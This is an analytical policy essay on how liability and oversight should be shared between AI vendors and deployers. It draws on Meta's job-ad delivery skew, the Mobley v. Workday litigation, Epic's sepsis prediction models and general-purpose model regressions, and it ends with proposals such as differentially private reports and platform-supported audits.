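Both courts decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that Facebook had discriminated, and the *Vargas* decision doesn't bind later courts. Platforms can also cite *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about content posted by Hamas. In that case, a federal appeals court in New York held that using an algorithm to match content with users is part of ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects. That reasoning applies less well to a claim about skew, because the claim doesn't depend on anything the advertiser wrote.

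The Justice Department's settlement with Meta left these questions untested. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over the kind of skew in college ad delivery that Imana and colleagues had measured. The suit relies on D.C. law, so the federal retreat from disparate impact doesn't prevent it.

### Workday as the employer's agent

A case about screening software has produced more detailed reasoning on vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to his complaint, he got none of them and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

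Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so he had to show that discrimination law covered it in some other way. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. In July 2024 she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue.

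Lin's reasoning depends on what the software does. She described it as "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, in her example, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over 40.

An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, which is a problem when employers can't inspect the vendor's decision rules. Chang argues that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. In his view, Workday's customers have that right because they can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and override individual decisions.

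An employer that advertises on Meta can do little of this beyond ending its campaign. The platform therefore controls more of the decision than Workday does, which strengthens the moral case for holding it responsible. But the employer's lack of control makes it harder to call the platform its agent. The employment-agency argument that failed against Workday might work better here, because an ad platform does help find candidates.

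California may offer an easier route. Its 2025 employment regulations define an agent as anyone acting for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. Deciding who hears about a vacancy seems to be such a function.

Tools that recommend candidates but leave the decision to a recruiter are harder to classify. In July 2025 Lin extended the case to HiredScore, a product of this kind that Workday had acquired. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. An employer whose recruiters really did examine each recommendation would therefore weaken the case against its vendor, because the recruiters would be making the decision and would bear more of the responsibility for it.

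The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed it to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for this step is low. Workday replied that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence", according to People of Color in Tech. Other applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

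In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The Californian court had decided otherwise in 2017, but Workday said that decision relied on the EEOC's reading of the law, and the Supreme Court had since told judges to stop deferring to agencies like this. The charitable arm of AARP, a lobbying group for older Americans, opposed Workday's argument, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

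Lin was not persuaded, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. Chang thinks a ruling on the evidence is probably still years away. He also argues that the agent theory would survive the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance, because the theory relies on the wording of Title VII and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

### A German ruling on auctions as control

In September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court held Meta liable for scam ads that its auction had helped to distribute. The case concerned fraud, not discrimination. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram to impersonate Finanzfluss, a German financial education brand, and its co-founder Thomas Kehl. The court ordered Meta to stop distributing these ads and profiles and to pay damages, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*. Each further violation could bring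 a fine of up to €250,000.

Meta's defence resembled the one it uses under Section 230. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a company from liability for content it merely hosts, provided the company doesn't know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Meta said it was a neutral host and that the user was responsible for an ad's content, targeting and placement. The court disagreed because Meta controls what people see through its ad auction and feed ranking.

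The same kind of auction decides who sees the mechanic ad, so the court's view of control would help someone bringing a discrimination claim. But the fake ads were unlawful whoever saw them, whereas a discrimination claim would challenge only the choice of audience for a lawful ad. The hosting exemption covers information that a user has stored, so it might not have protected Meta against a claim about its own choice of audience anyway.

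The court also ordered Meta to disclose how many views each fake received and how much Meta earned from it. A similar order in a discrimination case could produce figures that are missing from an advertiser's report.

The table sets out how much legal weight each decision carries.

| Case | Kind of decision | What it says about the vendor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch job ads (2025) | Equality body's opinion, not binding | Meta indirectly discriminated by gender in delivery | Whether Meta has to change anything |
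| *Vargas* and *Liapes* (2023) | Appeals court rulings that the claims could proceed | Section 230 did not block the claims | Whether Facebook discriminated |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (since 2023) | Early rulings by a trial court | A vendor can be the employer's agent | Whether the software discriminated |
| Frankfurt (2026) | Judgment after a hearing, not final | Auctioning and ranking ads amount to control | Whether the same reasoning covers skewed delivery |

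### What the contracts say

Vendors' contracts tend to assign responsibility to the customer. Rijo notes that Meta's existing terms cap its liability at $100 or the fees an advertiser paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and require advertisers to indemnify Meta against third-party claims. If a woman successfully sued Meta over a job ad, Meta might therefore try to recover the money from the employer. It isn't clear that the indemnity would cover a skew that Meta's own system produced.

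In October 2026 Meta announced new commercial terms, due to start on 30 October, with a section called "AI Features". The trade magazine Adweek reported that this section would make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI created or changed in their ads, even when Meta had switched the feature on itself. Under the earlier wording, advertisers were responsible for AI output only if they had chosen to use the tools, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Advertisers that objected could stop using Meta's products for business, but continuing to use them would count as accepting the terms.

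Those terms never took effect. Meta moved the effective date to 20 November, then took the text down on 5 November and announced that its existing terms would remain in force, as Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. The pause also covers the terms for AI-generated ads.

Most of the opposition was to another clause, which publishers feared would let Meta scrape their websites and use the content for AI products. Meta said it only wanted accurate information about goods for sale. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) reports that a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies. The UK's competition authority, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation. Advertisers avoided the AI clause largely because it was in the same package as the scraping clause.

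Some details of that clause remain uncertain. Rijo could not open Meta's preview to check Adweek's quotations. Adweek did not say which document the earlier wording came from, and that wording doesn't appear in Meta's main commercial terms of March 2024. It probably came from a separate set of terms for AI-generated ads, which Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* mentions by name. A claim that Meta had shifted "100%" of the liability came from AdCellerant, an advertising firm, not from the contract.

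The online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into a generative AI feature, and it has since turned off all such features. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers reports that Meta's AI tools offered customers discounts even when advertisers had turned promotions off.

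On its developer page, Meta tells advertisers to preview AI-generated ads before publishing them. But agency staff told Gray (2026, *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*) that Meta sometimes applies new features to ads that are already running, and a preview can't catch those changes. Ali and colleagues found that an ad's picture largely determined whether men or women saw it. If a new feature changed the neutral photograph an employer had carefully chosen for a job ad, it could also change who sees the ad, and the employer might not notice.

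A contract between Meta and an employer can't remove the rights of a woman who never saw the ad. It affects only which company finally pays. Chang thinks it sensible for the law to hold the real decision-maker liable and for the companies then to negotiate how to share the cost. That may work for Workday, which negotiates such clauses with large customers, but a garage can only accept Meta's standard terms or advertise elsewhere.

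### Should liability follow control?

One view is that whoever has the power to prevent a harm should be liable for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that skewed job ads lead to $10 million a year in successful claims, spread over 50,000 employers, and the platform could prevent them by spending $2 million a year. If the platform has to pay the claims, it saves $8 million a year by fixing the system. If the employers pay instead, each loses an average of $200 a year, and hardly any would find it worthwhile to campaign for a fix they can't make themselves.

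The employers' reports don't contain enough information for them to solve this by moving to a less skewed platform. If the employers could tell which platform was less skewed, the threat of losing them would, in theory, give every platform a reason to improve.

Vendors can object that this much liability would make their business unworkable, but Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and survived. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a recruiter earns far more from a vacancy than a platform earns from a $50 ad. A platform facing large claims might turn small employers away or reduce its risk by showing job ads to fewer people, much as VRS sometimes seems to have done with other ads.

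The opposing view is that the deployer should stay liable, since it decided to use the system and profits from it. An employer that could escape liability by buying a tool would have little reason to ask whether the tool was fair. The employer also makes some choices that no vendor can make for it, such as whether to keep running an ad after a report shows that 96% of its audience is male. An applicant can usually identify the employer but may never learn which vendor's software it used.

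Supporters of this view also expect liable deployers to put pressure on vendors. The events of October 2026 suggest that pressure can work, since Meta withdrew its terms, but it took publishers' associations, regulators and a court order. Advertisers acting alone achieved less. Some agencies pulled their ads to remove unwanted AI edits, while Meta reported 26% growth in advertising revenue that quarter. If a large agency can do little more than switch a feature off, liability won't give a garage much influence over the delivery system.

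Leaving liability with the deployer also risks punishing whoever happens to be closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on errors by the operators or pilots, although the design of the systems had also contributed.

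The recruiter a garage names as its overseer could easily end up in that position. Their name is on the weekly reports, so a regulator or an angry manager could ask why they didn't act, even though the most they could do was pause the ad. Elish's argument is about how people assign blame and doesn't show that an operator is never at fault. A recruiter who ignored a clearly skewed report for a month would deserve some of the blame.

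A court can hold more than one party liable, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The fairest arrangement would probably let an applicant claim against either company, then divide the cost between them according to what each could have seen and changed. An employer that knowingly kept a skewed campaign running would pay a substantial share. Meta's reports don't show race, so an employer that had set up its campaign carefully would pay little or nothing for a racial skew.

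This would work only if the law also limited indemnities, since otherwise a platform could use its standard terms to pass its share back to the employer. Courts would also need evidence of how the skew arose. The presumption that the Dutch Institute applied would help, because a platform that withheld its records would risk losing the case.

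## Do other AI systems bought from vendors pose the same problem?

If courts divided liability according to what each company could see and change, an advertiser would usually owe little. A hospital that buys a prediction model might owe much more, because it can look up what happened to every patient the model scored. So advertisers' experience may not be a good guide for other buyers.

The table compares a job ad with three other purchases: a tool that screens job applicants, a model that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, and a general-purpose AI model that a business uses through an online service. It describes typical arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

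| | Job ad | Hiring tool | Hospital prediction model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The platform, which offers a menu of goals | The vendor designs the scoring; the employer writes the job description | The vendor chooses what to predict; the hospital can set the score that triggers an alert | The provider trains the model; the deployer writes its instructions |
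| Does the deployer see each output? | No, only totals | Yes, though it may look only at the shortlist | Yes | Yes, if it keeps logs |
| Does it hold outcome data? | Only for people who saw the ad | Only for people it hires | For nearly all patients, flagged or not | Depends on the task |
| Can it override an output? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a check comes before the output takes effect |
| Can it switch vendor? | Yes, but rivals also rank by predicted response | Yes, within the terms of its contract | It can turn the model off, but replacing the records system is much harder | Usually, after new tests |
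| Who decides on updates? | The platform | Usually the vendor | Partly the hospital | The provider |

### Hiring tools keep the rejected applicants on file

Punzi and colleagues divide AI screening into five stages. Software extracts the facts from each CV and from the job description, then turns both into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It either scores applicants by how well their vectors match the job's or gets a recommendation from a language model, then ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

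One common score is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a is the applicant's vector and b is the job's. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Older CV-screening tools counted shared keywords. If a garage asked for "engine diagnostics" and an applicant wrote "fault-finding on motors", such a tool might wrongly reject the applicant, but the recruiter could see which words were missing. A tool that uses vectors would probably match the two phrases because they mean much the same, but it is harder to inspect. If it scored one CV at 0.62 and another at 0.71, the recruiter couldn't tell why from the numbers.

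The employer can test the results without an explanation because it holds every application, including the rejected ones, whereas an advertiser has no such records for people who never saw its ad. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a chain of garages, and the tool shortlists 28 of the men (14%) and 12 of the women (6%). The significance test described earlier for paired ads gives a Z of about 2.7, above the 1.96 threshold for skew. New York City's bias audits use the same kind of comparison. The chain could do it without the vendor if it knew the applicants' sex, and could then ask a recruiter to read a sample of the rejected women's CVs.

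The chain still wouldn't know how well the applicants it didn't hire would have done the job, so it couldn't fully check whether the scores predict good work. It also sees only its own applicants. If the same software turned one person down at dozens of companies, as Derek Mobley alleges in his case against Workday, each employer would see a single rejection, and only the vendor could see the pattern.

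Testing the tool wouldn't reveal a skew in who saw the ad either. If hardly any women applied, a tool that shortlisted men and women at the same rate would pass the test and still produce a shortlist with hardly any women on it.

The recruiter's final say helps in individual cases, but the experiment with HR and banking professionals showed that advice can shift the overall pattern of decisions even when people are free to ignore it. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist also has no chance to disagree with a rejection.

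### Hospitals can check the vendor's figures

Hospitals provide the best evidence that a deployer can test a model it didn't build. The US company Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic also offers its customers prediction models that run inside this software. One estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment.

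Epic released the first version of the sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold tested, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

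The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted Epic's analysis but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. Epic had chosen what counted as success, much as an ad platform does when it optimizes for clicks and the employer wants suitable applicants. But the hospital could use its medical records to apply a different definition and find that the tool was less accurate than claimed.

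The first version also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may add little. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed these criticisms. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital could tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

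| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its results also broadly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so vendors don't always overstate performance.

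The differences between sites show why a hospital still needs to do its own tests. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. It could learn this only from its own patients. An advertiser also needs local evidence but lacks the records to produce it.

Wong and colleagues also checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major differences beyond that.

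Seeing every output also creates work for staff. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the study, about 41 developed sepsis. At the threshold in the table, the model would catch about 25 of them and also flag about 163 patients who didn't have it. Scores update every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Doctors can override any alert, but they may start ignoring alerts altogether. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, which reduces the number without making the remaining ones more accurate.

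Hospital outcome data isn't perfect either. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert might also prompt those orders, which would make the model's prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, which suggests this effect was small. A hospital also has records on the patients its model never flagged, so it can count the recorded sepsis cases the model missed.

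Hospitals also seem to have some control over updates. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital can therefore test a new version before adopting it, which Meta's advertisers can't do with a new delivery model. But it can also keep using a weak model for years after a better one appears.

The sepsis model wasn't the only one to fall short. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's figures with outside results for four more models:

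| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled result of outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of the outside studies covered only particular groups, such as cancer patients, for whom prediction may be harder than for the patients in Epic's own tests. That weakens the case against Epic, but it also gives a cancer hospital good reason not to rely on a performance figure from general wards.

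### How many hospitals check?

Many hospitals don't use their power. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports national survey results for hospitals with machine learning in their records systems. In 2024, 70.7% of them said they had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 62.6% a year earlier. The share that had checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. After introducing their models, 58.1% continued to evaluate all or most of them.

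These figures include models that hospitals built themselves, and the rates for bought models may well be lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on an analysis of the 2023 survey, which found that hospitals that did local checks had more often developed their own tools than used their records vendor's. The University of Minnesota's summary of that analysis describes a growing divide between well-funded hospitals and the rest. A small rural hospital may have all the outcome data it needs but nobody to analyse it, and it would then depend on the vendor's figures nearly as much as an advertiser does.

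The survey also relies on hospitals' own reports, and a check can mean anything from a careful study to a glance at the vendor's own results. The American Hospital Association (2026) included questions about AI in this year's survey, so newer figures should follow.

Hospitals may face more pressure to check the AI models they buy. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, assigned separate responsibilities to AI developers, healthcare organisations and physicians. Sharing responsibility this way is more reasonable for hospitals than for advertisers, because a hospital that didn't test a model usually could have.

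### When the provider changes the system

A business that uses a general-purpose model can state its objective in ordinary language. For instance, an employer could ask the model to draft job ads that appeal equally to men and women, and then read every draft. It can also store all the outputs and ask the model the same test questions each morning.

Bias tests are easier here than in advertising. A business could ask for 500 staff references, then repeat the requests with only the employees' names changed from men's to women's. No rival bids or changing audience would interfere with the comparison. Bias might not be visible in any single reference, so the business would have to compare the two sets as a whole, but it would have everything it needed to do that.

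But the business can't prevent the system from changing. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened the performance of Claude Code, its programming agent, for some users. The changes also affected Cowork, another of its agents, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit developers use to build their own agents, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One of them changed how much reasoning effort the model applied.

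Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so users described very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, had not changed. Anthropic fixed all three problems by 20 April. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

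Businesses that connected directly to Anthropic's models through its programming interface (API) escaped those changes, but they had been affected by three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted some of the output. Anthropic's internal checks didn't catch the problems right away, and it took numerous user reports to reveal them, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the company closed the incident on 17 September.

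The 2025 bugs were accidents and the 2026 changes were product decisions, but in both cases a deployer would have seen the answers get worse while the model's name stayed the same. Refusing to move to a newer model would not have prevented either.

A deployer that ran its own tests might have noticed. Suppose a business has a set of test questions that the model normally passes 90% of the time. If a fault hits 16% of requests and spoils half of the answers that would have passed, the pass rate falls to 82.8%. About 160 test runs during the fault would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If the fault hit only 1% of requests, the business would need about 35,000 runs for the same chance. Its own tests can catch a serious decline quickly and cheaply, but will probably miss a slight one. They also won't reveal the cause, which only the provider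 can investigate.

This is still a much better position than an advertiser's. The business chooses the questions and decides what counts as a good answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's own measurements.

### Who decides what an agent may do?

Agents complicate the division of control because they take actions as well as answer questions. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues for separating two kinds of authority. The provider should control what its most capable models can do, since it is likely to see dangerous abilities first. The organisation using the agent should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, such as sending a contract to a customer or changing a live database, because it knows the context and bears the consequences.

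The paper compares policies in several places and finds most support for this view in Singapore's framework for agents and the voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act leans more towards the provider. Wang, who works for Ond Holdings, favours a scheme that records, for each important action, the first check of whether it is allowed, the assumptions behind it, any approval and the outcome. The record would belong to the deployer and would work with any vendor's agent. The argument is based on policy documents and existing products, so it doesn't show that organisations using such a scheme make better decisions.

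Wang worries that providers could end up with "authority without consequence". Advertisers have the opposite problem, because an employer may have to answer for a skewed audience that it had no authority to change. The proposal wouldn't help the employer much, since a deployer can approve an action only if the system presents it first.

Some harm can go unnoticed even when an agent presents its actions for review. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A manager reviewing each discount individually might have approved many of them and still lost money by the end of the month.

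An improved version did much better in Anthropic's office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A rule requiring approval for expensive giveaways would have prevented the PlayStation giveaway. As in the hospital results, success at the developer's own site didn't carry over to the customer's.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act doesn't necessarily treat agents as high-risk. A company might therefore be able to review its agent's actions but have no duty under Article 26 to do so.

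### Is advertising too extreme a case?

A sceptic could object that advertising combines nearly every disadvantage a deployer can have. Few other purchases restrict the deployer as much, so conclusions about advertisers might wrongly suggest that oversight is hopeless elsewhere.

The objection is right about how much deployers can do. In outside studies of Epic's first sepsis model, hospitals compared its scores with what happened to their patients and found that it performed worse than advertised. So at least some buyers can assess a vendor's model without access to its inner workings. An employer can likewise examine rejected applications, and a business can test a general-purpose model every day, without that access.

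Advertising may also look unusually bad because it is easier to study. An outside researcher can buy an ad cheaply but can't buy access to a hospital's records system or an employer's screening software. So having more evidence of skew in ads doesn't show that ads are more skewed than hiring shortlists.

But some of the advertisers' problems appear elsewhere. A biased shortlist, like a skewed audience, may consist of decisions that each look reasonable. Epic's use of billing codes shows that a vendor's objective can differ from the buyer's even when a doctor reviews every alert. Vendors also supply the first performance figures in all these cases, but a hospital can replace them with its own, which an advertiser mostly can't do. Advertising is therefore a poor guide to the limits of oversight in general, but a useful warning about what reviewers will miss if they check outputs one at a time.

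It also helps to compare systems by how people use them, as well as by industry. Suppose a clinic lets software double-book the patients it expects to miss their appointments. Nobody reviews each booking, and the harm would depend on which patients regularly end up waiting. The clinic would therefore have to monitor totals, as an advertiser does, but it would still have the appointment records to do so.

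Some recruitment tools are closer to advertising than to screening. A tool that searches the internet for promising candidates gives the employer a list of people to contact. The employer can examine everyone on the list, but the people left off it never applied, so there is no file of rejected candidates to check.

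## What would deployers need from vendors for oversight to work?

A deployer can't check on people whom an ad platform or candidate-search tool left out, because the deployer has no records of them. The vendor has those records, so most proposals for making oversight work call for the vendor to provide information or a setting that only it can build. Few vendors have tried these proposals in full, but most of the proposals have some precedent.

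### A report with the missing baseline

Meta has already produced a report for the outside reviewer of its Variance Reduction System (VRS) that contains most of what an advertiser needs. According to Imana and colleagues, the report compared the actual audience of each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions with the ad's eligible audience. An employer with the same comparison for its own job ad could measure the skew in who saw it without a census or a second ad.

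The report would need to add costs and counts of people. The settlement's formula also excluded users whose gender Meta didn't know, so balanced figures might describe only part of the audience on a platform with many such users.

The main objection is privacy, because an employer that advertised to a short list of people could use a breakdown by race to learn about individuals. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the figures, so that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

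*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) describes a standard way to do this for counts of people, which is to add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people when ε is 0.1. If an ad reached 600 men and 400 women, the reported share of men would typically be off by about 1 percentage point. If it reached 60 men and 40 women, the error would be about 10 points, so the platform would do better to withhold the breakdown.

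Race is harder to handle in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data such as race. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say the ban applies even if a platform otherwise has a legal basis for using the data. The ban probably doesn't cover a report compiled after delivery, because the report doesn't affect who sees the ad, but ordinary privacy law still applies. Using estimated race to correct delivery would be legally riskier. Sex isn't on the EU's list of sensitive data, so a report on the mechanic ad's gender skew wouldn't face the restrictions on such data.

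### A minimum share for each group

An employer that found a skew would still need a way to correct it. If the platform let employers set a minimum share, as suggested earlier, the employer could specify, for example, that at least 40% of the people who see the ad should be women. The platform would then raise bids for women until their share reached 40%, much as VRS does.

With VRS, however, the advertiser doesn't choose the target. Corpus and Koenecke note that advertisers can opt in by labelling a campaign as housing, employment or credit, but the target is then always the platform's eligible audience. Advertisers can't change it to the local population or a certain share of Spanish speakers. Researchers have proposed building fairness constraints into the auction or adjusting advertisers' bids, but advertisers can't do either themselves.

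A dishonest employer might ask for an audience of at least 95% men. The platform could prevent this by capping each group's minimum at its share of the eligible audience. If 44% of eligible users were women, an employer could require up to 44% women or up to 56% men, and neither minimum would force the other group below its share. The setting would still refer openly to sex, so regulators would have to confirm it was lawful.

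Imana and colleagues cite research showing that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part. A voluntary setting would avoid that problem and help employers that want a balanced audience, but it would leave everyone else's ads as skewed as before. A rule for all job ads would also cover employers that don't care about balance.

### Switching off the predictions

A platform could also stop using predictions about individuals in auctions for job ads. In the earlier example, the system expected 2% of men and 1.5% of women to click on the mechanic ad. Suppose it used 1.75% for everyone. At the original bid of $10, the ad's total value would be 0.195, just below the rival's 0.20, so nobody would see it. At $10.50, the total would be about 0.204, and both men and women would see it. The average viewer would be one-eighth less likely to click than when only men saw the ad.

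The closest legal precedent concerns users' feeds. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the largest platforms must offer users at least one recommender system (software that selects and orders content) that isn't based on profiling. The EDPB adds that platforms must not nudge users towards the profiling option, and must stop collecting data to profile them while the non-profiling option is on. Employers have no equivalent right for their ads.

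Switching off predictions wouldn't help if the skew came from rival advertisers bidding more to reach women. The platform would also have to remove personal predictions from the whole formula, including the quality score. Facebook's reach goal ignores clicks, yet most of the paired job ads tested under it were still skewed.

### A comparison run

An employer that only wanted to find the cause could ask the platform to switch off predictions for a small, random part of its campaign. That part would face the same rivals at the same hours, so any difference between its audience and the main audience would come from the predictions. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes a similar test for social media, in which an auditor compares a user's feed with a baseline feed without seeing the algorithm's code. The employer would pay for some less relevant impressions,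 but a few hundred would be enough to reveal a large skew.

A clearer explanation of each ad could also help. In *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, Zard, Goga and colleagues want platforms to tell users separately what the advertiser chose, what the platform inferred and how the delivery algorithm optimized. They found that platforms almost never tell users which choices were the advertiser's. In one test, YouTube's explanations to users who had opted out of personalisation mentioned only age and general location, although the users' search terms had triggered the ads.

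Such explanations reach only people who see the ad. A report to the advertiser could use the same approach to show which auctions to reach women the ad lost because of low predicted interest and which it lost to higher bids.

### Notice when the model changes

A comparison made in March may be out of date by June if the vendor has changed its model. Hospitals can keep an old version of Epic's sepsis model while they test the new one, and vendors of hiring tools or general-purpose models could similarly keep old versions available for a few months. Vendors would still need to be able to withdraw an unsafe version.

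Ad platforms would find this much harder, because all their advertisers compete in the same auctions and a frozen model would stop learning from new ads and clicks. Notifying advertisers of changes is more realistic. Platforms change their systems so often that a notice for every change would be useless, but they could send one whenever their own tests showed that the average audience for job ads had shifted by more than, say, 2 percentage points. A US court has already ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

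A vendor can't notify deployers of faults it hasn't detected, such as the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. So deployers that can run their own tests would still need to run them.

### Letting auditors question the model

Outside auditors now work backwards from who saw an ad, so they have to rule out other causes such as rival bids. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose letting vetted researchers examine the predictions directly, which they call platform-supported auditing. For the mechanic ad, it would work like this:

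1. The auditor recruits volunteers of known sex who are qualified mechanics, and uploads the ad and the list of volunteers.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each volunteer, meaning its prediction of how likely they are to engage with the ad. It holds factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many volunteers fall into each range of scores, adds noise to the counts and sends them to the auditor.
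4. The auditor tests whether equally qualified men and women received similar scores.

The noise matters because scores can reveal private facts. A high score for an ad about disability support, for instance, suggests that someone is disabled or cares for a disabled person. Imana and colleagues calculate that with the noise, an audit would typically need about four times as many volunteers, and at most 6.34 times as many.

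The design also largely addresses the trade-secret objection that platforms raised early in their discussions with the researchers, because the auditor never sees the code, the training data or the model's weights. Every query reveals a little about the volunteers, so a privacy budget would limit auditors' queries. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) estimates that a major platform could build such an interface in 6 to 12 months, but warns that noise can hide small but meaningful effects in minority groups.

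Equal scores wouldn't guarantee a balanced audience, because rival bids can skew it too. An auditor would therefore need delivery figures as well as scores.

Imana and colleagues analysed the method mathematically and left building it with a platform to future work. The method depends on the platform querying the same model it uses for real ads and reporting the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues expect legal penalties to discourage cheating and cite Volkswagen, which paid heavily for breaking emissions rules. But the risk of penalties hadn't stopped Volkswagen from making its cars run cleaner during official tests. Auditors should therefore also run ordinary ads that the platform can't easily recognise as tests.

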